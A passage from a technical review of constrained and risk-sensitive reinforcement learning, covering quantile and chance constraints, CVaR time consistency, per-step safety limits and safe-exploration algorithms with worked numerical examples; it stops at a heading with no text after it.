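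The added cost makes up the difference between the weighted average and the plain one:

c̃(s, a) = (μ − 1)(c(s, a) + γ q_α(s′)).

In the example, it is +6 for the action that leads to 12 and −4 for the other. These average 1, the difference between 10 and 11.

The weight still depends on the policy, so Jung and colleagues compute c̃ for the policy used to collect the latest data and hold c̃ fixed during the update. This introduces little error as long as the new policy stays close to the old one, and the method they build on, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), already limits how much each update changes the policy.

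### The assumptions behind the added cost

The result assumes that the dynamics are deterministic, meaning that the state and action fix the next state. From a given starting state, all variation in cost then comes from the policy's random choices. The result also assumes that the distribution of total cost is smooth, with no single value that has positive probability, and that its cumulative distribution is close to a straight line around the quantile. The smoothness condition excludes every earlier example policy that spends one of a few fixed amounts. The added cost must also change gradually as the policy changes.

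Even under these assumptions, the formula is approximate. The bound on its error contains the factor 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount rate. This factor is 100 when γ is 0.99, the value Jung and colleagues use, and infinite when γ is 1, the value needed for a budget because a budget limits the undiscounted total.

### Estimating the tail

To compute the weights, the algorithm needs the density of the total cost in its upper tail, where it has few samples. One option is to assume a normal distribution. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, study this option in a method called worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), which constrains CVaR. One version estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the total cost and then uses the formula for a normal distribution,

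CVaR_α = μ + σ φ(z_α)/(1 − α),

where φ is the standard normal density and z_α is the standard normal quantile. At α = 0.95 this is about μ + 2.06σ.

The formula can underestimate the tail badly. If a policy uses 12 units with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, its mean is 1.2 and its standard deviation is 3.6, so the formula gives a CVaR of about 8.6 and the policy appears to satisfy a limit of 10. Its true CVaR is 12, and it exceeds a budget of 10 in 10% of episodes, twice the 5% that a 95% test allows.

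Yang and colleagues demonstrated the problem themselves with a toy game in which a spy gathers information on successive missions and leaves traces each time. When every spy completed 100 missions, total costs were roughly normal, and the method kept CVaR within its limit. In another version, spies who gathered too little information retired after five missions, which split the costs into two clusters. The formula, which assumes normally distributed costs, failed when the constraint covered the worst 10% of outcomes and worked only when it covered at least the worst 70%. A version of WCSAC that learned the quantiles with a neural network stayed within the limit at every level tested.

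Jung and colleagues instead fit a Weibull distribution to the tail:

P(X > x) ≈ exp(−(x/b)ᵏ).

A neural network outputs the Weibull curve's scale b and shape k separately for each state. The tail falls exponentially when k = 1, faster when k is larger, and more slowly when k is smaller, so the fit can follow tails that a normal distribution cannot. Another network estimates 25 quantiles, at levels from 0.02 to 0.98. The Weibull curve is fitted to the highest eight, so it is an extrapolation beyond the 0.98 level.

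The exact weights varied too much from sample to sample to use in training, so the implementation replaces each weight with 1 plus its logarithm, and limits the logarithm to between −0.5 and 0.5. The agents in the experiments therefore trained on a modified version of the added cost in the theorem.

### The 2022 experiment

Jung and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks in which a robot moves to one goal after another and avoids obstacles. Each episode lasted up to 1,000 steps. Each step in contact with an obstacle cost 1, and the budget was 15. They trained agents with target breach probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, using ten random seeds, and measured how many of the latest 100 episodes exceeded the budget.

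Agents trained with an expected-cost constraint kept their average cost near 15, but breached the budget in about 35% of episodes (about 30% on the hardest task). WCSAC with the normal approximation met its targets on the simplest task and missed them on the other two. A CVaR constraint is stricter than a quantile constraint at the same level, so WCSAC should have been more cautious than necessary. When Jung and colleagues used a Weibull tail in WCSAC on one of the tasks it had failed, it met the targets, which suggests that the normal approximation was the problem.

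The quantile method stayed close to its targets on all three tasks, which meant exceeding the budget in about one episode in ten, or one in five. Jung and colleagues point out that hitting the target exactly lets the agent use its whole allowance and earn more reward. An agent that maximises reward under a chance constraint has reason to use up its permitted breaches whenever they increase its reward.

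Agents trained on two tasks with targets of 0.05 and 0.02 also met those targets, but took longer. The results are better than the theory alone would predict, because the tasks do not fit its assumptions. Two of them place new goals at random, so the dynamics are not deterministic, and contact costs come in whole units, so the total cost does not have a smooth distribution.

### Tilted quantile gradients

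Li, Ruan and Geng (2024), in *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, avoid both the added cost and the fitted tail. Let F(x; θ) be the probability that the total is at most x under a policy with parameters θ, and let f be its density. By definition F(q; θ) = α at the quantile q. As θ changes, q must move so that this equation still holds. Differentiating it gives

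∇q = −∇F(q; θ) / f(q; θ).

The density is hard to estimate, but it is positive, so dropping it changes the gradient's length but not its direction. The remaining term, −∇F, is the gradient of P(X > q), which the algorithm can estimate by sampling. The algorithm records which totals exceed its current estimate of q and makes the actions that led to them less likely. The published update formula instead penalizes totals at or below q, which would encourage spending and appears to be a sign error. After each batch, the algorithm moves its estimate of q part of the way towards the quantile observed in that batch.

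The "tilt" concerns the penalty λ. A standard Lagrangian method changes λ in proportion to q − B, the agent's quantile minus the budget. If the budget is 15 and an untrained agent's quantile is 60, λ rises in proportion to 45. Once the agent becomes cautious, λ can fall in proportion to at most 15, even if the quantile drops to zero. The penalty therefore overshoots early in training and comes down slowly, while the agent gives up reward it could safely earn.

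Li and colleagues correct this with two update rates. The rate is (F̂ + κ)/(1 + κ) when q is at or above the budget and (1 − F̂ + κ)/(1 + κ) when q is below it, where F̂ is the share of sampled quantile estimates within the budget and κ is a small constant. At the start of training, when F̂ is near zero, a κ of 0.1 makes the rate about 0.09 for increases and about 1 for decreases. The slower increase prevents overshooting, but it may also leave an unsafe policy in use for longer.

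The method provably converges to an optimal policy if, among other conditions, the Lagrangian objective is strictly concave in the policy's parameters. This condition does not generally hold when the policy is a neural network.

Li and colleagues compared their method with that of Jung and colleagues on three similar robot tasks, again with a budget of 15, over five random seeds. Agents trained under an expected-cost constraint kept within the budget in fewer than 70% of episodes. The two quantile methods gave these averages:

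| Task | Required share within budget | Jung and colleagues: share | Li and colleagues: share | Jung and colleagues: reward | Li and colleagues: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goals | 90% | 92% | 89% | 8.6 | 16.1 |
| Fixed goals | 95% | 97% | 95% | 2.1 | 14.2 |
| Random goals | 90% | 91% | 90% | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| Random goals | 95% | 97% | 94% | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Moving obstacles | 90% | 92% | 90% | 0.33 | 0.77 |
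| Moving obstacles | 95% | 94% | 93% | −1.43 | −0.66 |

The newer method earned more reward in every case. Li and colleagues conclude that it fully meets the safety requirements, but its average falls one or two percentage points short in three of the six cases. Part of the extra reward may therefore come from extra breaches, though a few points of safety are unlikely to explain a rise from 2.1 to 14.2. At the 95% level, the method without the tilt earned 10.3 on the fixed-goal task and 5.3 on the random-goal task. The sampled gradient thus accounts for most of the improvement on the fixed-goal task, and the tilt for most of it on the random-goal task.

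### Computing the breach probability step by step

The methods above estimate the tail from finished episodes. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, instead work backwards through the episode, as one does for expected reward. This is possible because the probability of a breach, unlike a quantile, is the mean of a variable that equals 1 if the agent breaches the budget and 0 otherwise. The only extra information needed at each step is the remaining budget.

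Let v_h(s, b) be the probability that the agent eventually breaches its budget, given that it is in state s at step h with b units left. If the policy takes action a there, then

v_h(s, b) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) v_{h+1}(s′, b − c(s, a)),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. After the last step, v is 1 if b is negative and 0 otherwise.

In the earlier two-step example, an agent with a budget of 10 first loses 10 or 0 with equal probability, and can then spend 10 for a reward. If it always spends, v at the second step is 1 when nothing is left and 0 when 10 is left, so the breach probability at the start is ½. If it spends only when 10 is left, v is 0 in both cases, so the breach probability at the start is 0.

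Lu and Yi study discounted costs over infinitely many steps. To keep the calculation finite, they stop at a step after which the remaining discounted cost must be negligible, and set aside a small part of the budget to cover it. They also round the budget down and each cost up to a multiple of a fixed unit, so every real breach also counts as a breach in the rounded calculation. The rounding can also lead the method to reject safe policies. For example, with a unit of 1, ten costs of 0.3 count as 10 instead of 3. A smaller unit reduces this overcounting but makes the table of values larger.

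### Learning with a certificate

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the algorithm samples each state-action pair n times. For each pair, it then forms the set of transition distributions that are statistically compatible with the samples. At every step of the backward calculation, it uses the distribution in this set that makes a breach most likely. Lu and Yi call the result a Bellman distributional certificate. It is an upper bound on the true breach probability if the sets contain the true distributions.

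With high probability they all do, and the bound then holds for every policy at once. This matters because the algorithm chooses its policy after looking at the data. If it tested each policy separately, it would have to allow for the chance that one of an enormous number of unsafe policies passed by luck.

The algorithm returns the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose certificate is low enough, or reports that it has found none. With S states and A actions, the number of samples it needs is, up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the number of possible next states,

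S A [ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ].

Here ε is the permitted shortfall in reward and ρ is a safety margin. The returned policy must satisfy the original chance constraint, but its reward is only guaranteed to be at most ε below that of the best policy whose breach probability, in the rounded calculation, is at most δ − ρ. Lu and Yi also prove a lower bound showing that any algorithm with this guarantee needs about as many samples in the worst case.

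These results concern the number of samples, not computing time. They assume that a planner can find the best certified policy, but Lu and Yi show that exact planning is NP-hard even when the transitions are known and deterministic. Their proof encodes the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Each step offers one item, with its value as the reward and its weight as the cost.

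In a simulated electricity network with 14 nodes and one battery, Lu and Yi allowed total line overload to exceed its limit with probability 0.15. With 5,000 samples per state and action, their algorithm found the best deterministic policy in all 60 trials. They compared it with a method that constrains expected cost tightly enough for Markov's inequality to guarantee the same limit on breach probability. That method returned no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer. With many more, its reward came within about 0.2% of the best, so the main advantage of Lu and Yi's algorithm on this problem was that it needed less data.

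### Why the margin must be positive

The sample bound grows without limit as the margin ρ approaches zero. With γ = 0.99, the safety term is 100/ρ² for each state and action, before constants, which comes to a million samples for a margin of 0.01 and a hundred million for a margin of 0.001. Since ρ cannot exceed δ, a very small δ also makes the bound very large.

This guarantee cannot hold for a δ of exactly zero, because it would require a policy with a breach probability of −ρ or less, and probabilities cannot be negative. The algorithm also rules out a δ of zero, because it accepts a policy only if its certificate is at most δ − ¾ρ, which would then be negative. It would therefore reject even a policy that never takes an action that would exceed the remaining budget, although the certificate for such a policy can be exactly zero whatever the transition probabilities are.

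Lu and Yi also give a method that trains a random policy from sampled episodes without estimating the transitions. It tests the policy on new episodes and accepts it if the observed breach rate plus ρ/2 is at most δ. For a margin ρ of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the test needs about 74,000 episodes. If δ is zero, the policy fails even when no test episode contains a breach.

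## Risk judged at the start and risk judged again later

Constraints on the mean, a risk measure or a quantile all apply to the distribution of total cost as seen before the first step. Researchers call such constraints static. A static constraint applies across all episodes together and sets no separate rule for an episode that has already gone badly.

Suppose the budget is 10. The first step costs 6 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent can take a reward of 1 at a cost of 5, or decline. If it always takes the reward, its total cost is 5 with probability 0.95 and 11 with probability 0.05. This policy satisfies a 5% chance constraint, and no other policy earns more.

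An agent that has just lost 6 has 4 units left, and it will exceed the budget only if it takes the reward. But the constraint allows a breach in 5% of episodes, and these are the episodes that use up that allowance, so the agent has no reason to decline. It also has no reason to limit the size of the breach, which a chance constraint ignores. An agent that declined after a loss would never exceed the budget and would earn 0.95 on average, but under the chance constraint this counts as the worse policy.

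### Changing the plan midway

If the operator applied the same 5% limit again after the loss, the plan would fail, because the probability of a breach is now 1. The plan was acceptable at the start and is now unacceptable, although nothing unforeseen has happened. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, call an agent time-consistent if it later makes the choices that it assumed it would make when it planned. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) describes the same property by calling an agent inconsistent if new information can change its mind about which of two outcomes is riskier.

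Gagne and Dayan give an example for CVaR, restated here in costs. The agent reaches a state B with probability 0.1 and otherwise finishes at no cost. At B it chooses between a certain cost of 2 and a gamble that costs 4 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise. From the start, the worst tenth of outcomes are the episodes that reach B, so the 90% CVaR is the average cost at B, which is 2 for the certain cost and 1.3 for the gamble. The agent therefore plans to gamble. Once it is at B, the worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes cost 4, so an agent that applies the 90% CVaR again will abandon the gamble for the certain cost of 2.

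One remedy is to hold the agent to its first judgement. At B it should then average over all outcomes, because all of them lie in the tail as judged from the start. Gagne and Dayan call this precommitment and show its effect in one small grid. The agent earns 3 by leaving on the right and loses 2 by leaving on the left. Any move may slip it down a row, with slips twice as likely when it moves right, and falling off the bottom loses 15. With CVaR over the worst 18% of outcomes, the precommitted agent headed right from every square, even in the bottom row, where an agent that started there at the same risk level would have quit. An agent that reapplied the 18% level at each step set off to the right but turned back after slipping.

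Whether a static measure counts as inconsistent depends partly on how one defines the later problem. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) notes that a static measure has more than one possible set of step-by-step equations, and each set defines a different later problem for which the policy should still be optimal. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) cites a proof that static CVaR is consistent with a CVaR whose level varies over time, but notes that the right sequence of levels is hard to derive.

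### Why the best policy may depend on history

If the operator of the 6-then-5 task replaces the chance constraint with a limit of 10 on the 95% CVaR, the average total cost of the worst 5% of episodes must be at most 10. These are the episodes with a cost of 6 at the first step. The agent may take the reward in them with probability at most 0.8, since 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 6 = 10. A policy that doesn't depend on the first cost must use this probability in every episode, so its expected reward is at most 0.8. A policy that depends on the first cost can always take the reward when that cost is 0 and take it with probability 0.8 when it is 6, for an expected reward of 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99.

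The state at the second step is the same in both cases, so the best policy depends on history. That policy still exceeds the budget in 4% of episodes, because the agent uses its memory to take all the risk the CVaR constraint allows rather than to stay within the budget.

*Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026) reports that the best policy is history-dependent for most static measures, and lists the mean and the largest and smallest possible totals as exceptions. When costs are undiscounted, entropic risk on its own is another. If the agent has spent c and will spend a further Y, then

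E[exp(β(c + Y))] = exp(βc) E[exp(βY)].

Under entropic risk, the past cost multiplies the result for every available action by the same factor, so it never changes which action is best. An agent that minimises entropic risk is therefore time-consistent, but for the same reason it ignores how much of a budget it has used.

### Two ways to add memory to the state

An agent does not need its whole history to optimise static CVaR. One extra variable is enough, and researchers have tried two candidates.

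The first is the running total. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) credits the foundational version to Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott in 2011. Their version uses the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, as the training methods described earlier do, with an outer search for the best ν. The drawbacks are that the running total can take very many values and that the resulting policy is optimal for only one level α.

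The second candidate is the risk level itself, which is easiest to follow as the tail fraction y = 1−α. CVaR is the highest average cost that one can produce by reweighting the outcomes, if the weights average 1 and none exceeds 1/y. The reweighting can be done one step at a time. Let C(s, y) be the CVaR of the cost from state s onwards. For a fixed policy that takes action a in s,

C(s, y) = c(s, a) + max over ξ of Σ p(s′ | s, a) ξ(s′) C(s′, y ξ(s′)),

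where ξ(s′) is the weight on next state s′. In Gagne and Dayan's example, y starts at 0.1 and all the weight goes on B, so ξ(B) = 10 and the tail fraction at B is 0.1 × 10 = 1. At a tail fraction of 1, CVaR is the plain average, which is why the precommitted agent averages over everything that can happen at B.

In 2015 Yinlam Chow, Aviv Tamar, Shie Mannor and Marco Pavone turned this formula into a planning method by choosing the best action for every combination of state and tail fraction. A tail fraction lies between 0 and 1, so it is easy to put on a grid. A single table of actions seemed to give the best policy for every starting tail fraction. Many later papers built on the method.

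### Why planning on risk levels can fail

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the method can give the wrong answer however fine the grid. Their counterexample, restated here in costs and rescaled to suit a budget of 10, needs only one decision. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 always costs 9. In state 1, a safe action costs 10, and a risky action costs 15 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The operator wants the lowest average cost over the worst half of outcomes.

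With the safe action, the worst half consists of the episodes that start in state 1, and the CVaR is 10. With the risky action, the worst half contains the 20% of episodes with a cost of 15 and another 30% with a cost of 9, so the CVaR is (0.2 × 15 + 0.3 × 9)/0.5 = 11.4. The best achievable value is 10, but the method returns 9.6. Under a CVaR limit of 9.8, it would wrongly indicate that a feasible policy exists.

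The error arises because the method chooses an action separately for each value of z, the share of the tail's weight that falls on state 1. The safe action's highest cost is 10, at z = 1, and the risky action's is 11.4, at z = 0.4. The method avoids both by choosing the risky action at z = 1 and the safe one at z = 0.4, so the highest cost it finds is 9.6, at z = 0.6. A real agent has to settle on one way of acting in state 1, because z is only used to compute CVaR and the agent can't observe it during the episode.

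In a larger example, this time with rewards, the method computes a CVaR of 100 and picks an action whose true CVaR is 0, although another action would give 50. Hau and colleagues show that such losses can be arbitrarily large. Their result does not affect planning with the running total, and the formula for C(s, y) remains correct for a policy that does not depend on y. A similar method is also exact for the quantile, because there the agent minimises over both the policy and how the tail is divided among next states, and the order of two minimisations makes no difference. Hau and colleagues' result casts some doubt on the grid experiment above, because Gagne and Dayan computed their precommitted policy with the 2015 method.

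Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the failure to what they call the evaluation gap, the difference between the value that the method computes for a policy and the policy's true CVaR. The gap is zero exactly when one can assign a tail fraction to every point in every possible history so that three conditions hold:

- each complete history ends with a tail fraction equal to the starting fraction times that history's weight in the true CVaR;
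- at every step, the weights implied by the changes in tail fraction average 1;
- at every step, the action taken is the one that the policy prescribes for that state and tail fraction.

They apply this test to the larger example. The agent goes to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and state 2 gives a reward of 200. In state 1, action 2 gives a reward of 0, action 3 gives −100 or 400 with equal probability, and action 1 is riskier still. For a starting tail fraction of 0.5, the method produces a policy that takes action 1 in state 1 if the tail fraction there is above 0.5, and action 2 otherwise. The method calculates that the fraction stays at 0.5, so the agent takes action 2. But under action 2, the worst half of outcomes all pass through state 1, so the first two conditions require a tail fraction of 1 there. The third condition requires it to be at most 0.5, so no assignment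 satisfies all three, and the computed value is too optimistic.

Some policies that depend on the tail fraction have no gap. If the agent instead takes action 3 at fractions of 0.5 and above, and action 2 below, the method computes the correct value of 50, which is also the best possible. Godbout and Durand prove, however, that no single policy of this kind can be best for every starting level. The best action in state 1 is action 2 for a starting level of 0.25, action 3 for 0.5 and action 1 for 0.75, but the agent arrives there with a tail fraction of 0.5 in all three cases. A deterministic policy can prescribe only one action for that state and tail fraction. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest, but the method then loses one of its main advantages.

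### Judging risk again at every step

A dynamic risk measure assesses risk again at each step. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) gives the formal condition for such a measure to be time-consistent. If two plans have the same cost now, and the first will be no riskier than the second at the next step, then the first must be no riskier now. Under a few further conditions, every time-consistent measure has a recursive form, which applies a one-step risk measure to the risk that remains after that step. Reinforcement learning papers often use "dynamic" to mean this recursive form, although *Ergodic Risk Measures* notes that a dynamic measure need not be recursive or time-consistent.

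The standard example is iterated CVaR, which Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, studied for agents that have to learn an unknown MDP. In costs, the recursion is

V_h(s) = c(s, a) + CVaR_α[V_{h+1}(s′)],

where s′ is the random next state and V is zero after the last step. At each step, the recursion ranks the possible next states by the risk that lies beyond them and averages over the worst 1−α. The agent can work backwards as usual, and some policy that depends only on the current state and step is optimal.

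Du and colleagues illustrate iterated CVaR with a choice between two medical treatments, each with two uncertain stages. Each stage goes badly with probability 0.05 under treatment 1 and 0.01 under treatment 2. Two bad stages mean death, with a cost of 1. One bad stage has a cost of 0.4 under treatment 1 and 0.5 under treatment 2, and a full cure has a cost of 0. At α = 0.95, the bad branch of treatment 1 fills the tail at both stages, so its iterated CVaR is 1, the same as for certain death. The bad branch of treatment 2 fills only a fifth of the tail. Its value is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 after a bad first stage and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 after a good one. The value at the start is therefore 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2.

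Du and colleagues use the example to argue that minimising static CVaR would lead to treatment 1, the one with more deaths. They calculate static values of 0.43 for treatment 1 and 0.501 for treatment 2. The second figure is wrong because it assumes that a cost of 0.5 occurs in 4.99% of cases, when it occurs in only 1.98%. The correct value is 0.2, so treatment 2 is better under both static and iterated CVaR. The two measures still differ in how bad they rate treatment 1. Compared with a treatment whose cost is always 0.5, treatment 1 is better under static CVaR and worse under iterated CVaR.

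Iterated CVaR is usually the more cautious measure, because it averages the tail of values that are already tail averages. Gagne and Dayan extend their example to show that an agent considering only the worst tenth of outcomes at every step would accept a sure loss of 4 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of losing 5. In their grid, the same kind of agent quit immediately.

Iterated CVaR is not always more cautious than static CVaR, though. Suppose that the first step leads with equal probability to a state that costs 10 or to a state that costs 20 with probability 0.025 and nothing otherwise. At α = 0.95, both states have a CVaR of 10, so the iterated CVaR is also 10. But the worst 5% of totals consist of 1.25% at 20 and 3.75% at 10, so the static CVaR, which is their average, is 12.5. This policy therefore meets a limit of 10 on iterated CVaR but exceeds the same limit on static CVaR. *Provably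 Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) also finds that dynamic measures are sometimes too aggressive and sometimes too conservative, because they treat each step's variance separately and miss how costs at different steps move together.

Static measures are also much easier to interpret. An operator can check a static CVaR against records by averaging the worst 5% of past totals. An iterated CVaR of 0.2 does not generally correspond to any such average. As Du and colleagues note, it is not even the average over the worst 5% of the worst 5%, which for treatment 2 would be 0.52. With a dynamic measure, however, the agent will carry out its own plan, and planning needs no extra variable. An operator therefore has reason to prefer it if they want every later decision to be defensible when the agent makes it. An operator who answers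 for results over many episodes has good reason to prefer the static measure.

### What iterated CVaR still permits

Consistency over time does not keep an agent within its budget. In the 6-then-5 task, always taking the reward has an iterated 95% CVaR of 6 + 5 = 11, so a limit of 10 rules it out. If the first loss has probability 0.02 instead of 0.05, the iterated CVaR falls to 0.02 × 6/0.05 + 5 = 7.4. The policy then meets the limit, even though it exceeds the budget in 2% of episodes.

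Checking the limit of 10 again at the second step would not help if the check covered only future costs. Collecting the reward adds a cost of 5, which passes the check even if the agent has already incurred 6 and the total would be 11. Past costs drop out of the recursion, as they do for entropic risk, so the limit would have to shrink as costs accumulate.

As α approaches 1, the average over the worst next states becomes a maximum:

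V_h(s) = c(s, a) + max over possible s′ of V_{h+1}(s′).

Du and colleagues call this limiting case worst-path reinforcement learning. V is now the largest total that can occur, and static and iterated CVaR agree. Always taking the reward has a value of 11, however rare the first loss is, so a limit of 10 rules it out. Under this limit the final total can never exceed 10. If costs are never negative, the running total can't either, so the limit acts as a hard budget. But the agent again needs memory to earn as much as possible within it. A deterministic policy that ignores the first cost must always decline and earns nothing, while one that declines only after a loss earns 0.95.

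Learning also becomes harder as the measure becomes stricter. Du and colleagues' regret bound for iterated CVaR contains a factor that can grow to (1−α)^(−(H−1)/2), which is about 700,000 for α = 0.95 and 10 steps. The factor is smaller if no reachable state is very unlikely to be visited. When the measure is the worst path, the exact probabilities don't matter, and the agent only has to learn which transitions are possible. Their algorithm treats a transition it has never seen as impossible, so it accounts for a dangerous one only after it has occurred. Its total regret stays bounded however many episodes it runs, but the bound grows as the rarest transition becomes rarer. If a transition occurs once in 10,000 tries on average, an agent has a 37% chance of not seeing it in its first 10,000. Du and colleagues leave open how an agent could tell when it has seen enough to stop, because they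 have no confidence interval for the worst case.

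## Limits on each single step

The constraints so far apply to an episode's total cost, but many safety rules apply at every moment. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the examples of a minimum distance to obstacles and a maximum dose of a drug or radiation. Researchers call such rules instantaneous or state-wise constraints. A limit on cost requires c_t ≤ d at every step t, where c_t is the cost of that step and d is a fixed cap. A limit on states forbids the agent from entering a set of unsafe states. It becomes a limit on cost if entering an unsafe state costs 1, everything else costs 0, and d is 0.

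*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, gives the example of a robot that holds a glass and may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface. The robot can check this rule from its current state alone. An agent can't check a budget this way, because whether a cost of 3 stays within the budget depends on the costs already incurred.

### Certain, probable and average limits

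Like limits on the total, limits on each step come in several strengths:

- The certain form requires P(c_t ≤ d) = 1 at every step.
- The probable form allows a breach with a small probability. The allowance may apply to each step separately, P(c_t > d) ≤ δ, or jointly to the event that any step of the episode breaches the cap.
- The average form requires only E[c_t] ≤ d at every step.

The average form again allows individual costs far above the cap, if they are rare enough.

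A constraint can be weaker than its name suggests. In the survey by Wachi and colleagues, the standard "state constraint" limits the expected, usually discounted, number of visits to unsafe states. If the limit is above zero, the agent may sometimes enter those states.

### Why step limits do not add up to a budget

Suppose an episode has five steps, a budget of 10 and a cap of 3 per step. An agent that spends 3 at every step obeys the cap but spends 15 in total.

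A cap of B/H, which is 2 here, guarantees that the budget is kept. But it forbids any single cost of 6, even if the other four steps cost 1 each and the total would be exactly 10. The operator could set different caps for different steps, such as 1, 1, 6, 1 and 1, but only if they know when the expensive step will come. If it could come at any of the five steps, every cap must be at least 6, and the caps together allow a total of 30.

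A limit on the average cost of each step is even weaker. If an episode has five independent steps, and each costs 20 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, the mean cost is 2 per step and 10 per episode. The agent still spends at least 20 in 41% of episodes.

A small probability of breach at each step also becomes a large one over many steps. If an agent has a 5% chance of breaching the cap at each of 50 independent steps, the probability of at least one breach is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. To bring this down to about 5%, the operator has to reduce the allowed probability to 0.1% per step. For an episode of a million steps, the same overall risk would require an allowed probability of about one in 20 million per step.

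By Boole's inequality, the probability of a breach somewhere is at most the sum of the probabilities at each step, whether or not the steps are independent. Allowing a 0.1% chance at each of 50 steps therefore keeps the total at or below 5%. As Wachi and colleagues explain, the same inequality lets researchers replace a joint limit, which is hard to handle directly, with a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps. Any policy that meets the new limit also meets the joint limit, but the new limit can be much stricter. For example, if 1% of a policy's episodes contain 25 unsafe steps and the rest contain none, the probability of a breach is 1%, but the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.25. The policy meets a joint limit of 5% but fails a limit of 0.05 on the expected number.

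### Dead ends

An agent can obey the cap at every step and then reach a state where every available action breaks it. Suppose the cap is 3, entering a corridor costs 1, and every action inside the corridor costs 4. The agent is allowed to enter, but once inside it has no allowed action. Budgets create the same problem. A drone that has used 6 of its 10 units to fly out and needs 6 to fly home is still within its budget, but it can't get home without exceeding it.

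Whether an action is safe depends on what can follow it. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, study this problem with random transitions and a cost c(s, a, s′) that depends on the current state, the action and the next state. They give an example in which an action at step 3 meets the cap, but the agent then reaches an unsafe state at step 5 whatever it does at step 4.

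Their solution is to work backwards from the end of the episode. The safe states at the last step are those that meet the cap. At each earlier step, the agent may take action a in state s only if

- c(s, a, s′) ≤ d for every possible next state s′, and
- every possible s′ is a safe state for the next step.

A state is safe if it has at least one such action. In the corridor example, the inside of the corridor has none, so it is unsafe and the agent may not enter it. As in worst-path reinforcement learning, safety depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are.

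*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) avoids the backward calculation by assuming that the agent has an emergency stop, which returns it to the starting state from anywhere. Its method, MASE, estimates each action's cost and a margin of error, and the agent chooses only among actions whose estimate plus margin is within the cap. If the agent reaches a state with no such action, it uses the emergency stop. MASE then penalises the action that led there, more heavily when the cost estimates are more certain, so the agent learns to avoid dead ends.

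The result depends heavily on this assumption. A robot arm in a factory may have a suitable stop button, but an aircraft in flight does not. The paper acknowledges that stopping can be too expensive in hazardous places, where a person would have to step in, and leaves that case to future work.

### Learning from a known safe start

An agent that has to learn the costs cannot check in advance whether an unfamiliar action is within the cap. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021) solve this by assuming that the agent knows one safe action in every state and its exact cost, which must be strictly below the cap. The agent therefore always has a safe action available and can consider each step separately.

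The agent extrapolates to learn about other actions. Amani and colleagues assume that the cost is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, with unknown weights. Each noisy observation of a cost narrows the range of plausible weights. The agent tries a new action only if its cost would be within the cap for every set of weights still plausible. Among the actions that pass, it chooses the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward.

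The method also requires star convexity, which here means that the agent can choose any blend of the safe action and another action, so it can approach an unfamiliar action gradually. With high probability, the agent never breaches the cap while learning, and its total loss of reward grows with the square root of the number of actions taken, nearly as slowly as it does for algorithms that ignore safety.

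An agent that knows which action is safe but not its cost must first repeat that action to measure the gap g between the cost and the cap. Amani and colleagues show that for K episodes this takes between 16 log(K)/g² and 64 log(K)/g² repetitions. With 10,000 episodes, costs between 0 and 1 and a gap of 0.5, the agent needs roughly 590 to 2,360 repetitions.

Shi and colleagues also allow unsafe states, so they need to assume more. The agent must start with a safe subgraph, which consists of a policy and all the states it can lead to. For each step, the agent must also know the cost of one transition that stays within the cap. It must know which next states are possible after each action, though not how likely they are. If the agent wrongly believed that an action could lead to an unsafe state, it would never try that action, even if it were the best one. If it overlooked a possible unsafe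 state, it might enter that state. The proof also assumes star convexity and that actions with similar features have similar rewards and consequences.

Under these assumptions, with probability 1−p, the agent doesn't breach the cap at any step of any episode during training. This is much stronger than allowing a breach with probability p at each step or in each episode, because p covers the whole of training. p can also be very small without making the margins of error too wide, since they depend only on its logarithm. But p cannot be zero, because the margins would be infinite and the agent would never learn enough to leave the subgraph it started with.

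The agent also loses more reward when its starting policy runs close to the cap. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case and with enough episodes, any safe algorithm loses a total reward of at least H/(24Δ²). Here Δ is the gap between the cap and the known cost at the first step, minus an allowance for how much costs vary with the next state. With ten steps per episode and a Δ of 0.1, the minimum loss is about 42. A Δ of 0.01 raises it to about 4,200, which is more than an agent could earn in 400 episodes if each step gives a reward of at most 1.

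### Why safe learning needs prior knowledge

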